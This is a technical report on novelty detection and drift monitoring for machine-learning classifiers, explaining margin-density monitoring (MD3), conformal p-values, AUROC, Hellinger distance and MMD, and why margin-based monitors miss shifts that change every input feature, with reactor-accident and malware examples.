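# Novelty detection for extreme distribution shifts, and how it differs from drift monitoring

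## Classifiers, margins and the kinds of change in their inputs

Novelty detection is the task of recognising inputs that are unlike a machine-learning model's training data. It is needed most with classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed list of classes, because a classifier assigns one of those classes to every input, even one that belongs to none of them. Drift monitoring is the related task of checking whether the data reaching a model have changed as a whole since training. The two tasks use the same statistics but can give opposite results on the same data. An extreme shift changes all or nearly all input features at once, usually to values absent from the training data. Such a shift is a hard test for any method that relies only on where a classifier is uncertain.

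An ordinary classifier can only assign an input to one of the classes it was trained on, even if the input belongs to none of them. Kim, Chae and Koo (2024), in *Application of Open Set Recognition Method for Neural Network-based Models*, trained neural networks to diagnose accidents in a simulated pressurised-water reactor from 19 instrument signals, including coolant temperature, pressuriser pressure, steam flow and radiation inside the containment building. The simulator produced three kinds of accident: a loss of reactor coolant, a ruptured tube in a steam generator and a break in a main steam line. Each network was trained on two of the three and diagnosed those two without error, but it had to label any accident of the third kind as one of those two. Kim and colleagues warn that neural classifiers tend to assign a probability near 100% to such answers.

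In an accident, many instrument readings change at once. *A Sensor Fault-Tolerant Accident Diagnosis System* describes a similar simulation with 2,217 process parameters and uses 41 of them for diagnosis. All 41 changed in an unstable, non-linear way once an emergency began. More training data would help only to a limited extent. *Consistency Index-Based Sensor Fault Detection System for Nuclear Power Plant Emergency Situations* points out that real emergencies are too rare to supply it, and the simulator used instead is a simplified one-dimensional model that cannot reproduce every event of a real accident. In *An accident diagnosis algorithm with untrained accident identification*, Yang and Kim (2019) gave data from a steam line break to a network trained only on the other two accidents, and its diagnosis kept changing as the accident progressed. They argue that "don't know" is a better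 output than a wrong diagnosis in such a case.

### Decision boundary, margin and confidence

A classifier takes an input x, which is a list of feature values, and returns a label y. A linear support vector machine (SVM) chooses between two classes by the sign of w·x + b, where the weights w and the offset b come from training. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classifier switches from one class to another. For the SVM, this is the flat surface where w·x + b = 0. The margin is the zone around the boundary in which the classifier counts as uncertain. For the SVM, it is the band where |w·x + b| ≤ 1, which has width 2/‖w‖.

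Other classifiers have no such margin built in. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, define one using the gap between the probabilities of the two classes. Logistic regression outputs these probabilities directly, while an ensemble of decision trees derives them from the trees' votes. With a cutoff of 0.5 on the gap, an input falls inside the margin when the leading class has a probability of 75% or less. Their drift monitor tracks the margin density, which is the share of recent inputs that fall inside the margin.

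Neural classifiers usually report confidence through the softmax formula. The last layer produces one number per class, v₁, v₂ and so on, and softmax turns these into probabilities:

Pr(k) = exp(vₖ) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ)

The largest of these probabilities is the confidence score. If three accident classes receive the values 4, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. Doubling the values to 8, 2 and 0 raises the leading class to 99.7%. The formula only compares the classes with one another, and its results add up to 100% for every input, so it does not measure how poorly all the classes fit. An input with high confidence therefore lies well to one side of the decision boundary, but it may be far from any training data. For example, a steam line break can lie deep in the region that the network assigns to coolant loss.

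### Which part of the distribution moves

Probability theory splits the joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y into two factors:

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X)

P(X) describes which inputs occur and how often, and P(Y|X) describes which labels go with a given input. In a covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives the example of a weather model that starts receiving winter data, while the same readings still imply the same weather. In medical diagnosis, P(Y|X) changes if the same symptoms come to indicate a different illness.

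Authors define concept drift more or less broadly. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) uses the term for any unforeseeable change over time in the process that generates the data, whether in P(X) or P(Y|X). According to *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), others reserve it for changes in P(Y|X), also known as real drift, and call changes in P(X) virtual drift or data drift. This report uses the broad sense from here on. The distinction between the factors matters in practice because the repairs differ. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, recommends retraining when P(Y|X) has changed and reweighting or recalibration when only P(X) has changed, since retraining in the second case uses labels for little gain.

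All of this assumes that old and new inputs overlap. The support of a distribution is the region of input space in which it produces data. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (2023) defines it simply as the set of points where the probability density is above zero. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, give the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening infection, from a patient's age alone. The covariate shift is inside the support if a hospital starts to see more young adults, who are already common in the training data, and outside it if the patients are much older than anyone in the training data. A new microbe that is especially dangerous to children changes P(Y|X) while the ages stay the same.

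Outside the support of the training distribution, the two factors cannot be distinguished. Chen and Xia (2026) explain in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the training distribution determines P(Y|X) only where it has probability, and every value of P(Y|X) elsewhere is equally consistent with it. A change in P(Y|X) at those points is therefore undefined, and no sample can estimate it. Chen and Xia instead pair each new input with nearby training inputs and compare labels across the pairs. This gives a well-defined number, but it is based on labels at different inputs.

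The same limit applies to Oda's working monitor, which measures how well the inputs alone reveal whether they came from an older or a newer window of data. The measure ranges from 0 to ln 2, where the windows separate completely. Above 90% of that maximum, the monitor reports the windows as incomparable, because a small measured change in P(Y|X) would then be no evidence that the relation between X and Y had stayed the same. The covariate shifts in Oda's benchmark all stay well below this threshold, so the benchmark did not test the rule.

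The steam line break also introduces a label that did not exist in training, which neither factor describes well. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2025) calls the arrival of new classes semantic shift and treats it as the standard setting for novelty detection. The practical difficulty for the classifier is much the same as with a very old sepsis patient, because in both cases the training data give no grounds for the answer.

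The number of features that shift is separate from how far they shift. *Learning from Data Streams* notes that a drift may affect only a subset of the features, and much work on drift concentrates on that case. Sethi and Kantardzic also simulated a shift of all features at once, which they call rare in real-world applications. Inputs can stay inside the training support when every feature shifts slightly, while a single broken sensor can put an input outside it. A combination of ordinary readings can also fall outside the support, as when a pressure and a temperature that are each common on their own never occurred together in training. In an extreme shift, usually every feature moves and the inputs fall outside the support.

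### Two questions

A novelty detector checks whether a single input is unlike the training data, while a drift monitor checks whether the population of inputs has changed. Jaziri and colleagues formulate novelty detection as a hypothesis test on one sample x, which came either from the training distribution P or from some other distribution Q. A drift monitor needs a batch or a stream of inputs, and compares its distribution with that of reference data.

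The sepsis model's patient population can change without any single patient being unusual, as it would if every patient in a month were thirty years old. Conversely, one 104-year-old among ten thousand patients hardly changes the population statistics, but the model has no basis for its prediction about that patient.

Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, ran batch tests and single-image detectors on the same data. They trained a classifier on one collection of aerial photographs and tested it on matching classes from another, where accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%. Some batch tests detected the change reliably from as few as 16 images, while six single-image detectors separated old from new only moderately well. Each new photograph was only a little unusual, and the batch tests could combine that weak evidence.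 Single-image detectors would have the advantage with one bizarre image, because a batch test would dilute its evidence with that from the other images.

### From a score to an alarm

Most detectors reduce an input to one number, a score s(x), and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Here a higher score means a stranger input, though some papers score familiarity instead. For example, Yang and Kim used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then rebuilds it, and took the reconstruction error as the score.

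An engineer can set the threshold without examples of novel inputs, which are usually unavailable, by scoring normal data held out from training and choosing a high quantile of those scores. With the threshold at the 95th percentile, about 5% of future normal inputs will raise an alarm. Yang and Kim instead used the largest error seen during training. This method is simple, but a network tends to reconstruct its training data better than new data, so the false alarm rate on new data is unknown.

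A conformal p-value expresses the same comparison as a rank. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, compute it from n held-out normal inputs, the calibration data. With high scores counting as strange, the formula is:

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s(x)) / (n + 1)

If the nine calibration scores are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.4 and 1.6, a new input that scores 1.5 has one calibration score above it, so p = (1 + 1)/10 = 0.2. Inputs that score 6 and 600 both get p = 1/10, because the p-value depends only on how many calibration scores are above the input's score, not on how far it exceeds them. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), however strange the input, so an alarm at p ≤ 0.001 requires at least 999 calibration scores.

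If x comes from the same distribution as the calibration data, the chance that p(x) is at most t is itself at most t, for any t. This holds for every score function, but only on average over possible calibration sets, and each user has just one. With 99 calibration scores and an alarm at p ≤ 0.05, the actual false-alarm rate averages 5% across users, with a standard deviation of about two percentage points. Bates and colleagues therefore also construct stricter p-values that are valid for a chosen large fraction of users.

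The p-values of many inputs can't simply be pooled to draw a conclusion about the population either, because they all depend on the same calibration scores. Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling p-values, treats them as independent. Bates and colleagues show that with three times as many test inputs as calibration scores, a pooled test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 20.5% of the time. Adjusting the test's critical value corrects this.

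The guarantee does not cover novel inputs. Randomly drawn scores would also produce valid p-values, but they would detect nothing. Even a sensible score can fail. Jaziri and colleagues, extending an earlier proof, show that whenever different inputs can share a score, some distributions that differ from the training distribution produce exactly the same distribution of scores. A detector using that score flags inputs from those distributions no more often than normal ones.

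### Measuring a detector

The false-alarm rate is the share of normal inputs that set off an alarm, and the detection rate is the share of novel inputs that do. Suppose the alarm goes off when p ≤ 0.2, which with the nine calibration scores above means any score over 1.4. Five normal test inputs score 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.7, and four novel ones score 1.0, 1.5, 2.4 and 6.0. One of the five normal inputs sets off an alarm, so the false-alarm rate is 20%. Three of the four novel inputs do, so the detection rate is 75%.

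Both figures change with the threshold, but the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the probability that a random novel input scores as stranger than a random normal one, so 50% is chance. In the example, the four novel inputs score higher than 3, 4, 5 and 5 of the five normal inputs, which makes 17 of 20 pairs, or 85%. Like the p-value, the AUROC uses only ranks, so raising the last score from 6 to 600 would leave it unchanged.

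A detector can have a respectable AUROC and still raise too many false alarms to be usable. The six single-image detectors that Almansour and Tonguz tested had AUROCs between 71% and 77% on the aerial photographs, but their false-positive rates were between 83% and 88% at a true-positive rate of 95%. If novel images are counted as the positives, a threshold that catches 95% of them would also flag more than four in five normal images.

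A drift monitor evaluates data by period or window, so its false-alarm rate is the share of unchanged periods or windows that set off an alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm grows with repeated testing. With a 1% rate per window, it reaches 63% over 100 independent windows. Sequential tests are designed to control this growth. Detection delay, the time or number of inputs between a change and the alarm, also matters for a drift monitor. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) sets out the usual priorities, which are to bound false alarms first and then shorten the average delay.

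Almansour and Tonguz divide the delay into the time to fill a window and the time to compute the test. At one input per second, a test on windows of 64 inputs needs about a minute to collect its data. A novelty detector can respond to the first strange input, but it may also be late when an accident unfolds gradually. In Yang and Kim's steam line break, the reconstruction error passed the threshold only in the later part of the run.

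False alarm rates are comparable only between papers that agree on what counts as normal. Bates and colleagues count an alarm as false when the input came from the reference distribution. Sethi and Kantardzic count it as false when the classifier's accuracy has not fallen, even if the data have changed. If a detector flags an input far outside the support of the reference distribution, but the classifier labels that input correctly, the alarm is correct under the first definition and false under the second.

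## How a margin monitor works and why it misses a shift of every feature

Many changes in a data stream leave a classifier's accuracy intact, and a monitor that raised an alarm for all of them would waste its users' time. Sethi and Kantardzic designed Margin Density Drift Detection (MD3) to react only to changes that are likely to reduce accuracy. It counts how many recent inputs fall inside the margin and ignores the rest of the input space, assuming that a harmful change will alter that count. It needs labels only after raising an alarm.

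### From the margin to an alarm

For a linear SVM, MD3 uses the band |w·x + b| ≤ 1. For classifiers without such a band, it trains an ensemble whose members each receive only part of the features. *Detecting Concept Drift in Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Andre, 2023), a bachelor thesis that re-implemented MD3, used 20 members with half of the features each. The members vote on every input, and the input counts as uncertain if the gap between the vote shares is at most the cutoff. The usual cutoff is 0.5, so a vote of 15 to 5 counts as uncertain but a vote of 16 to 4 does not.

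To set a baseline, MD3 first splits the training data into k parts. It trains on all but one part, measures margin density (MD) and accuracy on the part left out, and repeats this for each part. The averages are the reference values MD_ref and Acc_ref, and the standard deviations across the parts are σ_ref and σ_acc.

After deployment, each new input t contributes a value mₜ, which is 1 inside the margin and 0 outside. A moving average gives recent inputs more weight than old ones:

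MDₜ = λ · MDₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ) · mₜ, with λ = (N − 1)/N

N sets the length of the memory. MD3 suspects drift when the average has moved too far from its reference value:

|MDₜ − MD_ref| > θ · σ_ref

The user chooses θ, usually between 0 and 3. Suppose N is 1,000, the reference density is 10%, σ_ref is two percentage points and θ is 2, so the threshold is four points. If the true density jumps to 30%, the average crosses the threshold after about 220 inputs. If it drops to zero, this takes about 510 inputs, because the density changes by 10 points instead of 20.

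An alarm at this stage signals only a possible drift. To check it, MD3 collects the true labels for a batch of new inputs and measures the classifier's accuracy on them. If accuracy has fallen by more than θ · σ_acc, MD3 confirms the drift, retrains the classifier on the new labels and computes new reference values. Otherwise, the alarm was false and only the labelling effort is wasted. This check can filter out false alarms but can't detect a shift that left the margin density unchanged, because MD3 collects labels only after an alarm.

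The implementation in Menelaus, an open-source Python library of drift detectors, by default requires as many labels as the reference data had inputs. When those labels rule out drift, the code does not reset the moving average, so a harmless change that keeps the margin density high can trigger a new request for labels at the very next input. The library's default margin for an SVM also differs from the formula above because it divides the offset b by the second feature's weight before adding it to w·x. That division belongs in the equation for drawing a boundary in two dimensions. With an offset of 0.5 and a second weight of 0.1, the code uses an offset of 5 and counts inputs in the wrong part of the input space. Users can avoid this by supplying their own margin function.

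### Disagreement between features

MD3 relies on redundancy. Several features often carry the same information about the class, and a well-regularised classifier spreads its weights over them. If only some of those features change, the evidence conflicts and the input moves towards the decision boundary. In an SVM, the score is the sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b. Terms with the same sign add up to a large positive or negative score, while terms with opposite signs cancel and bring the score into the band between −1 and 1.

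The argument fails if the model relies almost entirely on one feature. A change in that feature then changes the prediction, because the other features have too little influence to offset it. Training the members of an ensemble on subsets of the features guards against this, since some members are trained without the dominant feature.

A small example shows the effect of changing more features. An ensemble uses six features, each with the value +1 for class A and −1 for class B. It has 20 members, one for each possible set of three features, and each member votes with the majority of its three values. The ensemble then receives a class A input with the signs of some values reversed.

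| Readings reversed | Members voting for B | Gap between vote shares | Inside the margin | Ensemble's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 20 | 1.0 | no | right |
| 1 | 0 of 20 | 1.0 | no | right |
| 2 | 4 of 20 | 0.6 | no | right |
| 3 | 10 of 20 | 0 | yes | tie |
| 4 | 16 of 20 | 0.6 | no | wrong |
| 5 | 20 of 20 | 1.0 | no | wrong |
| 6 | 20 of 20 | 1.0 | no | wrong |

The ensemble is as unanimous with six reversed readings as with none. Real inputs vary, so the margin density would rise over a range of reversals instead of at exactly three, but it would still fall again once nearly all the features had shifted.

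Sethi and Kantardzic ran a comparable experiment with 20 features, changing more and more of them. The margin density responded once 11 features had changed, and the error rose once 12 had. This supports the idea for partial changes, because the classifier tolerated the first ten and the monitor responded before the error rose. But that warning is of little use if the eleventh and twelfth features change at the same time.

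Whether MD3 detects a shift also depends on how quickly the features change. If they change one by one over thousands of inputs, the data pass through the margin on their way to the wrong side, slowly enough that MD3 can respond. An abrupt change of all features skips the margin. MD3 may miss even a shift that does pass through the margin, if it passes quickly. With the settings from the earlier example, 20 consecutive inputs inside the margin raise the moving average by only 1.8 percentage points, less than half the rise needed to trigger an alarm.

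### The same reading for a harmless and a harmful shift

Sethi and Kantardzic recorded the classifier's error, the margin density and the Hellinger distance, which measures how much two distributions differ without using the classifier, on four synthetic scenarios, A1 to A4. For the SVM, margin density barely distinguished A2 from A4. It changed by −0.04 in A2 and by −0.05 in A4, although the error did not rise in A2 and rose by 0.5 in A4.

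Shifting every input in the same direction can raise a classifier's error without raising its margin density. If every input x moves by the same amount δ, the SVM's score, w·x + b, changes by the constant w·δ. Suppose two equally common classes have scores centred on −3 and +3, each with a standard deviation of 1. About 2.3% of inputs lie inside the margin, and almost none are misclassified. If a shift then raises every score by 6, the negative class is centred on +3 and the positive class on +9. The classifier now labels nearly every input positive, so its error is about 50%, but the margin density falls from 2.3% to 1.1%.

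No choice of θ usefully separates A2 from A4. A threshold below 0.04 raises an alarm for both, and one above 0.05 for neither. The earlier version of MD3 used a fixed threshold on the density, which Andre set to the recommended 0.075. Neither scenario reaches it. A sensitive setting would at least start the label check, which would dismiss the alarm in A2 and confirm it in A4, but every harmless change of four points would then require a round of labelling.

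Even that remedy works only if the reference density is high enough. Margin density cannot fall below zero, so a drop cannot trigger an alarm when MD_ref is no larger than θ · σ_ref. With a reference density of 5% and cross-validation parts of 50 inputs each, sampling noise alone gives a standard deviation of about three percentage points. At θ = 2, the threshold is about six points, so even a completely empty margin does not trigger an alarm.

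Some implementations never raise an alarm when the density falls. *Comparing Methods for Detecting Concept Drift in Data Streams* (Barabašev, 2024) describes an algorithm for a test on malware in which drift is suspected only when the density rises above its reference value. A2 and A4 both lower the density, so neither would trigger an alarm. Andre observed changes in both directions when accuracy dropped, which is a good reason to keep the absolute value in the alarm rule.

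A novelty detector helps only if the shifted inputs land where there were no training data, so the figures for A4 alone are not enough to justify one. In the example of displaced classes above, a displacement of 6 moves the positive class to scores around +9, where there were no training data, so a novelty detector would flag inputs that the classifier labels correctly. The misclassified inputs have scores around +3, where the positive class used to be. If their individual features also match that class, the detector would treat them as normal. After a displacement of 12, both classes would be where there were no training data, and the detector could flag them all.

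In the extreme case, the two classes swap places. The inputs then have the same overall distribution as before, and only their labels have changed, so neither a drift monitor without labels nor a novelty detector can detect this change.

### Monitoring all of the confidence scores

Margin density records only whether each confidence score falls inside the margin. A monitor can instead compare the whole distribution of scores with a reference distribution, for example with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. This can detect scores moving away from the margin, including when the classifier becomes more confident, since confidence can keep growing as inputs move further from the training data.

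In the example with the displacement of 6, half the scores move from around −3 to around +3, and the other half from around +3 to around +9. The logistic function, which turns a score into a probability for two classes, gives 95.3% at a score of 3 and 99.99% at 9, so a monitor of average confidence over both halves would measure a rise of only about two percentage points. A test based on ranks would do better, since ranks do not depend on how the classifier scales its confidence.

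Monitoring confidence alone also ignores which class the model predicts. Scores of −3 and +3 indicate equal confidence in opposite classes, so the monitor would miss the half of the inputs that crossed the boundary. A simple addition is to track the share of each predicted class, which in this example changes from 50% each to nearly 100% positive. This change is a far stronger signal than the fall in margin density, but it could equally come from a real increase in positive cases.

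Testing the whole distribution causes false alarms. In A2, some inputs left the margin, so their confidence must have changed, but the classifier made no additional errors. With enough data, a test on the whole distribution would detect even much smaller changes of this kind. Such a monitor can be paired with MD3's label check, but it would trigger the check more often.

### What tests on other data found

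Feature monitors have this problem to a greater degree because they compare inputs without regard to the classifier. Sethi and Kantardzic tested MD3 on six real data sets to which they had added drift and on four from cybersecurity. They found that it raised significantly fewer false alarms than feature monitoring and performed comparably overall to a monitor with access to every label. The comparison of false alarms favours MD3 partly by definition, because any alarm counts as false if accuracy has not fallen, even when a feature monitor has correctly detected a change in an irrelevant feature.

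There are few independent tests of MD3. *SUDS* (Fellicious, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2024) describes MD3 among other methods, but its experiments use two other detectors that had public code and data. The two tests by Andre and Barabašev are bachelor theses. Both changed MD3 in ways that affect the result, and neither isolates a shift of every feature.

Andre used three synthetic data generators to make data sets with one drift each, either abrupt or spread over 500 to 20,000 inputs. The SVM version with the rule based on σ_ref detected the drift in the first possible batch, without a false alarm, in all 12 data sets from two of the generators. For all six data sets from the third, it raised an alarm before the drift began. Tuning θ could correct this for a given data set, but only with advance knowledge of the drift, and no single setting worked for all three generators.

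The tree ensembles did worse, raising false alarms on every synthetic data set. Their reference density and its standard deviation were both zero, which Andre attributes to overfitting. This makes the threshold θ · σ_ref zero for any θ, so a single input inside the margin triggers an alarm.

Andre's six variants performed poorly on real data. They raised alarms on 78% to 100% of the stable batches of weather and electricity data. On flight delays, three variants raised an alarm on every batch and three on none. Andre ran all of them without the moving average, the label check or retraining, so these are the rates of MD3's initial alarms, before any are confirmed. Andre concludes in the thesis that margin density is no longer related to accuracy after the first drift unless the classifier and its reference values are updated.

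Batch size probably explains part of the result. The weather data had 6,053 training inputs, so each of the five cross-validation parts held about 1,200, while a monthly test batch held 30. Sampling noise is more than six times as large in a batch of 30 as in a part of 1,200. If the parts differed only because of this noise, a threshold of two standard deviations would flag about 75% of monthly batches even without drift. For the yearly batches of 365 inputs, the same calculation gives about 27% for weather and 49% for electricity. The observed rates were 80% or higher for both, so noise cannot fully explain them.

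The definition of drift used for the real data adds some uncertainty. Andre counted a batch as drifting when a separate classifier's accuracy fell more than one standard deviation below its mean. About 16% of unchanged batches would meet that criterion by chance if accuracy were normally distributed.

In Barabašev's test, by contrast, the monitor hardly reacted. The classifier, which distinguished malware from harmless software, was trained on files from 2018 and tested on a stream from October 2019 to September 2020. MD3 detected no drift with θ above 0.5. It first detected drift in early February with θ at 0.25, and in November with θ at 0.1. Below 0.1, it confirmed drift in every second or third chunk of data, and retraining brought no gain. The useful range was therefore narrow and far below the customary value of 2. MD3 also missed the low accuracy of the first two months, which Barabašev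 thinks reflects feature changes that were still too small to affect the margin.

The implementation suggests other explanations. Barabašev trained 15 members on half of the features each, but measured how often each member was unsure on its own and averaged those rates. Members that confidently contradict one another do not raise this average, although MD3 is meant to capture such disagreement. The moving average may also have been too slow. According to the thesis, it is updated once per chunk, with N equal to the number of files in a chunk. The data set has about 134,000 files over 14 months, and Barabašev split each month into ten chunks, so each chunk has nearly 1,000 files. If the code follows the description, each update closes only about a thousandth of the gap between the moving average and the current rate, so after a year the average would have covered only about 12% of a permanent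 change.

The average F1 score, which combines precision and the share of malware found, was 0.946 without any updating. MD3 raised it to 0.983 and used 32,742 labels. A simpler policy, retraining every month on a 1% sample with no drift detection, reached 0.985 with 1,027 labels. Barabašev selected that sample from the files the classifier was least sure about, so this policy also depends on uncertainty, but retraining does not require an alarm.

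### The defence that such shifts are rare

Sethi and Kantardzic acknowledge that their method misses shifts of every feature, but argue that such shifts are rare in real applications and better handled by specialised novelty detectors for data streams. Leaving these shifts to another detector is reasonable for a method that aims to reduce the need for labels. Most changes affect only some features, and a monitor that does not respond to harmless changes far from the boundary will raise fewer false alarms.

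How rare such shifts are depends on what causes the features to change. If 20 features each had an independent 10% chance of changing in a given month, all of them would practically never change together. That calculation doesn't apply when the changes have a common cause. In the simulated reactor emergencies described earlier, all 41 of the parameters used for diagnosis changed once the emergency began. Such emergencies are rare, but when one happens, a shift of every feature is expected. A faulty software update that rescales every input would have a similar effect. An attacker who knows how the monitor works also has a reason to keep inputs out of the margin.

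Even if such shifts are rare, a single one can do a lot of damage. An ordinary drift that MD3 detects lasts until the model is retrained, but a missed one can continue until someone notices the errors by other means. In A4, half of the answers or more would be wrong in the meantime. Barabašev lists drift far from the margin first among the situations in which MD3 may fail, and tried to improve the method by adding a second monitor that trains a classifier to tell old data from new. The combination required both monitors to agree before retraining, which reduces false alarms but cannot catch a shift that MD3 misses. To catch one, an alarm from either monitor would have to be enough to trigger retraining.

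Labeling some inputs on a regular schedule would detect the shifts that a margin monitor misses, without any assumption about where the inputs land. Suppose a classifier normally misclassifies 5% of inputs and a shift raises this to 55%. If an expert labels ten random inputs and treats three or more errors as an alarm, the check detects the shift 97% of the time and gives a false alarm about 1% of the time. It would detect even a swap of the two classes.

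*Time to Retrain?* (Pham, Premkumar and colleagues, 2024) presents a more elaborate version of this approach, called CDSeer. The system groups recent inputs into clusters and has experts label a small sample from them, at most about 1% of the window. It then spreads those labels to neighbouring inputs and trains a second model on the result. A rise in disagreement between the deployed classifier and this second model signals drift. MD3 also relies on disagreement, but its voters were all trained on the same old data and can make the same mistakes. CDSeer trains its second model on labels collected after the change, so that model can disagree with the classifier even when all the classifier's voters agree.

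On a proprietary data set from the telecommunications company Ericsson, Pham and colleagues report that CDSeer had 57.1% better precision than an earlier method that also works with few labels, while using 99% fewer labels. They did not compare CDSeer with MD3, and they designed it for changes in P(Y|X) while the inputs keep their distribution, so its performance under an extreme shift is untested. It also depends on experts to label inputs correctly soon after they arrive, and operators who need a diagnosis within minutes of a reactor accident cannot wait for those labels.

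## Drift monitors that compare batches of data

A drift monitor can compare new inputs directly with older ones, without using labels or the classifier's margin. It detects a shift that moves every input deep into the region of one class, because the new inputs no longer resemble the old ones. But it also raises alarms for many changes that don't reduce the classifier's accuracy.

Most drift monitors share a simple design, described in *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors* (Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues, 2024). The monitor keeps a reference window of older data and a window of the most recent inputs. It may summarise each window, for example as a histogram or a set of clusters. It then computes a single number measuring how much the windows differ and raises an alarm if that number passes a threshold. The user can choose the threshold directly, estimate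 it from stable data or take it from a statistical test.

A fixed reference window holds data from the start of the period, so slow changes accumulate relative to it, including harmless ones such as seasonal changes. A sliding reference window directly follows the recent window, and because the two move together, the monitor may miss a slow change. It can detect an abrupt shift only for a limited time. With two windows of 1,000 inputs each, the difference peaks after 1,000 shifted inputs and disappears after 2,000, when both windows contain only shifted data.

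Larger windows reduce noise but delay the alarm. None of the publications that Lukats and colleagues reviewed discussed how to choose window sizes, so users have to rely on experience or guess.

### Tracking errors when labels are available

If correct labels arrive soon after each prediction, a monitor can track the classifier's errors. Sethi and Kantardzic describe the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which computes the share of errors so far, pₜ, and its standard deviation, sₜ = √(pₜ(1 − pₜ)/t). It stores both values from the moment when their sum was lowest, as p_min and s_min, and raises an alarm when:

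pₜ + sₜ ≥ p_min + 3 · s_min

If a classifier has had a 5% error rate over 1,000 inputs and a shift raises the rate to 55%, DDM needs about 27 more labels to raise an alarm. After 10,000 inputs at the 5% rate, it would need about 86, because new errors change the average more slowly when it covers more inputs. Adaptive Windowing (ADWIN) avoids this problem by discarding the older part of its window when two parts have clearly different error rates.

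Results for error trackers also depend on the classifier. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, ran DDM on a stream with gradual drift. With a naive Bayes classifier, DDM missed 70% of the drifts and raised a false alarm every 238,456 inputs on average. With a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as data arrive, it missed only 40% but raised a false alarm every 1,408 inputs on average. In their main test of ten error trackers on 16 data sets, gradual drift was generally harder to detect than abrupt drift.

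### Hellinger distance between histograms

Without labels, a monitor can compare the distribution of each feature in the two windows. Ditzler and Polikar (2011), in *Hellinger Distance Based Drift Detection for Nonstationary Environments*, divide each feature's range into about √N bins for a batch of N inputs. If pᵢ is the share of reference inputs in bin i and qᵢ the share of new inputs, the distance for that feature is:

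H = √( Σᵢ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² )

The distance is 0 for identical histograms and √2, or about 1.41, for histograms with no overlap. Some authors divide it by √2 to make the maximum 1. The monitor averages the distance over all features.

Ditzler and Polikar's monitor measures how much the distance has changed since the previous batch. It does not set a threshold on the distance itself, because random variation keeps the distance above zero even without drift. It raises an alarm if the size of the change exceeds the average of earlier changes by a chosen number of standard deviations. After an alarm, it replaces the reference data with the new batch; otherwise, it merges the new batch into the reference data. A steady drift can therefore go undetected, since each change in distance is similar to the earlier ones.

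In one of their simulations, two classes move in a circle and change places after half a turn. The overall distribution of the inputs is then the same as at the start, as in the earlier example of swapped classes, so the Hellinger distance returns to its minimum.

### One extreme input in a window of 1,000

A calculation for a single feature shows how many extreme inputs such a monitor needs to detect a shift. Assume a window of 1,000 independent inputs and 32 bins, each with a reasonable share of the normal data. Assume that extreme values land in an extra bin that was empty in the reference data, and that the reference histogram is known exactly, which is nearly true when the reference set is very large.

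Without any shift, the expected squared distance is about (32 − 1)/(4 × 1,000) = 0.00775, so the distance is about 0.088, with a standard deviation of about 0.011 across windows. One extreme input puts 0.001 of the window's data in the empty bin, which adds 0.001 to the squared distance. The distance rises to √0.00875, or about 0.094, which is well within the normal variation. If 5% of the inputs are extreme, they add about 0.051 to the squared distance, and the distance reaches 0.24.

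| Extreme inputs among 1,000 | Hellinger distance | Rise in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.088 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.094 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.121 | 3 |
| 50 | 0.242 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 1.414 | about 120 |

Seven extreme inputs in a window are enough to cross a threshold of three standard deviations, though a monitor that works in separate batches cannot detect them until the batch ends. If the reference data are also a sample of only 1,000 inputs, the normal distance rises to about 0.125 and crossing the threshold takes 14 extreme inputs.

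How the monitor handles values outside the old range matters more. Some software might put them in the outermost existing bin. With equally filled bins, one extreme input then has no measurable effect, and if 5% of inputs are extreme, the distance rises only to about 0.14. Refitting the bins to each batch would be worse. If a feature normally lies between 0 and 1 and one input is 1,000, 32 bins of equal width would each be about 31 wide. All the normal data would fall into the first bin, and the distance would drop to about 0.03.

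An input that is extreme in every feature is somewhat more likely to be detected. The average over 20 features still rises by only about 0.006, but if the features were independent, its standard deviation would fall to 0.0025, making the rise about two standard deviations. Real features usually depend on one another, so the gain is smaller.

### Comparing whole inputs

Separate histograms for each feature can miss a new combination of familiar values. A kernel two-sample test compares whole inputs instead. It uses a similarity function such as k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2σ²)), which is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for inputs that are much further apart than σ. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) combines three averages of this similarity:

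MMD² = mean k(old, old′) + mean k(new, new′) − 2 · mean k(old, new)

If both windows come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and cancel out, so MMD² is close to zero. After an extreme shift, old and new inputs have almost no similarity, so MMD² is about the sum of the two within-window averages. If each of these is 0.4, MMD² is about 0.8. To determine what counts as large, the test repeatedly shuffles all the inputs into two random windows and recomputes MMD².

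The MMD is less sensitive than the Hellinger distance to a few extreme inputs. If only a share f of the new window has shifted, the squared MMD is f² times its value for a complete shift, so it falls from 0.8 to 0.002 when only 5% of the inputs are extreme. In the Hellinger example, the squared distance grows roughly in proportion to f.

The kernel test also takes a lot of computation, because two windows of 1,000 inputs contain about two million pairs. In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) propose a label-free detector based on classical statistical process control. When computing power was limited, it was more likely than earlier methods to detect real changes.

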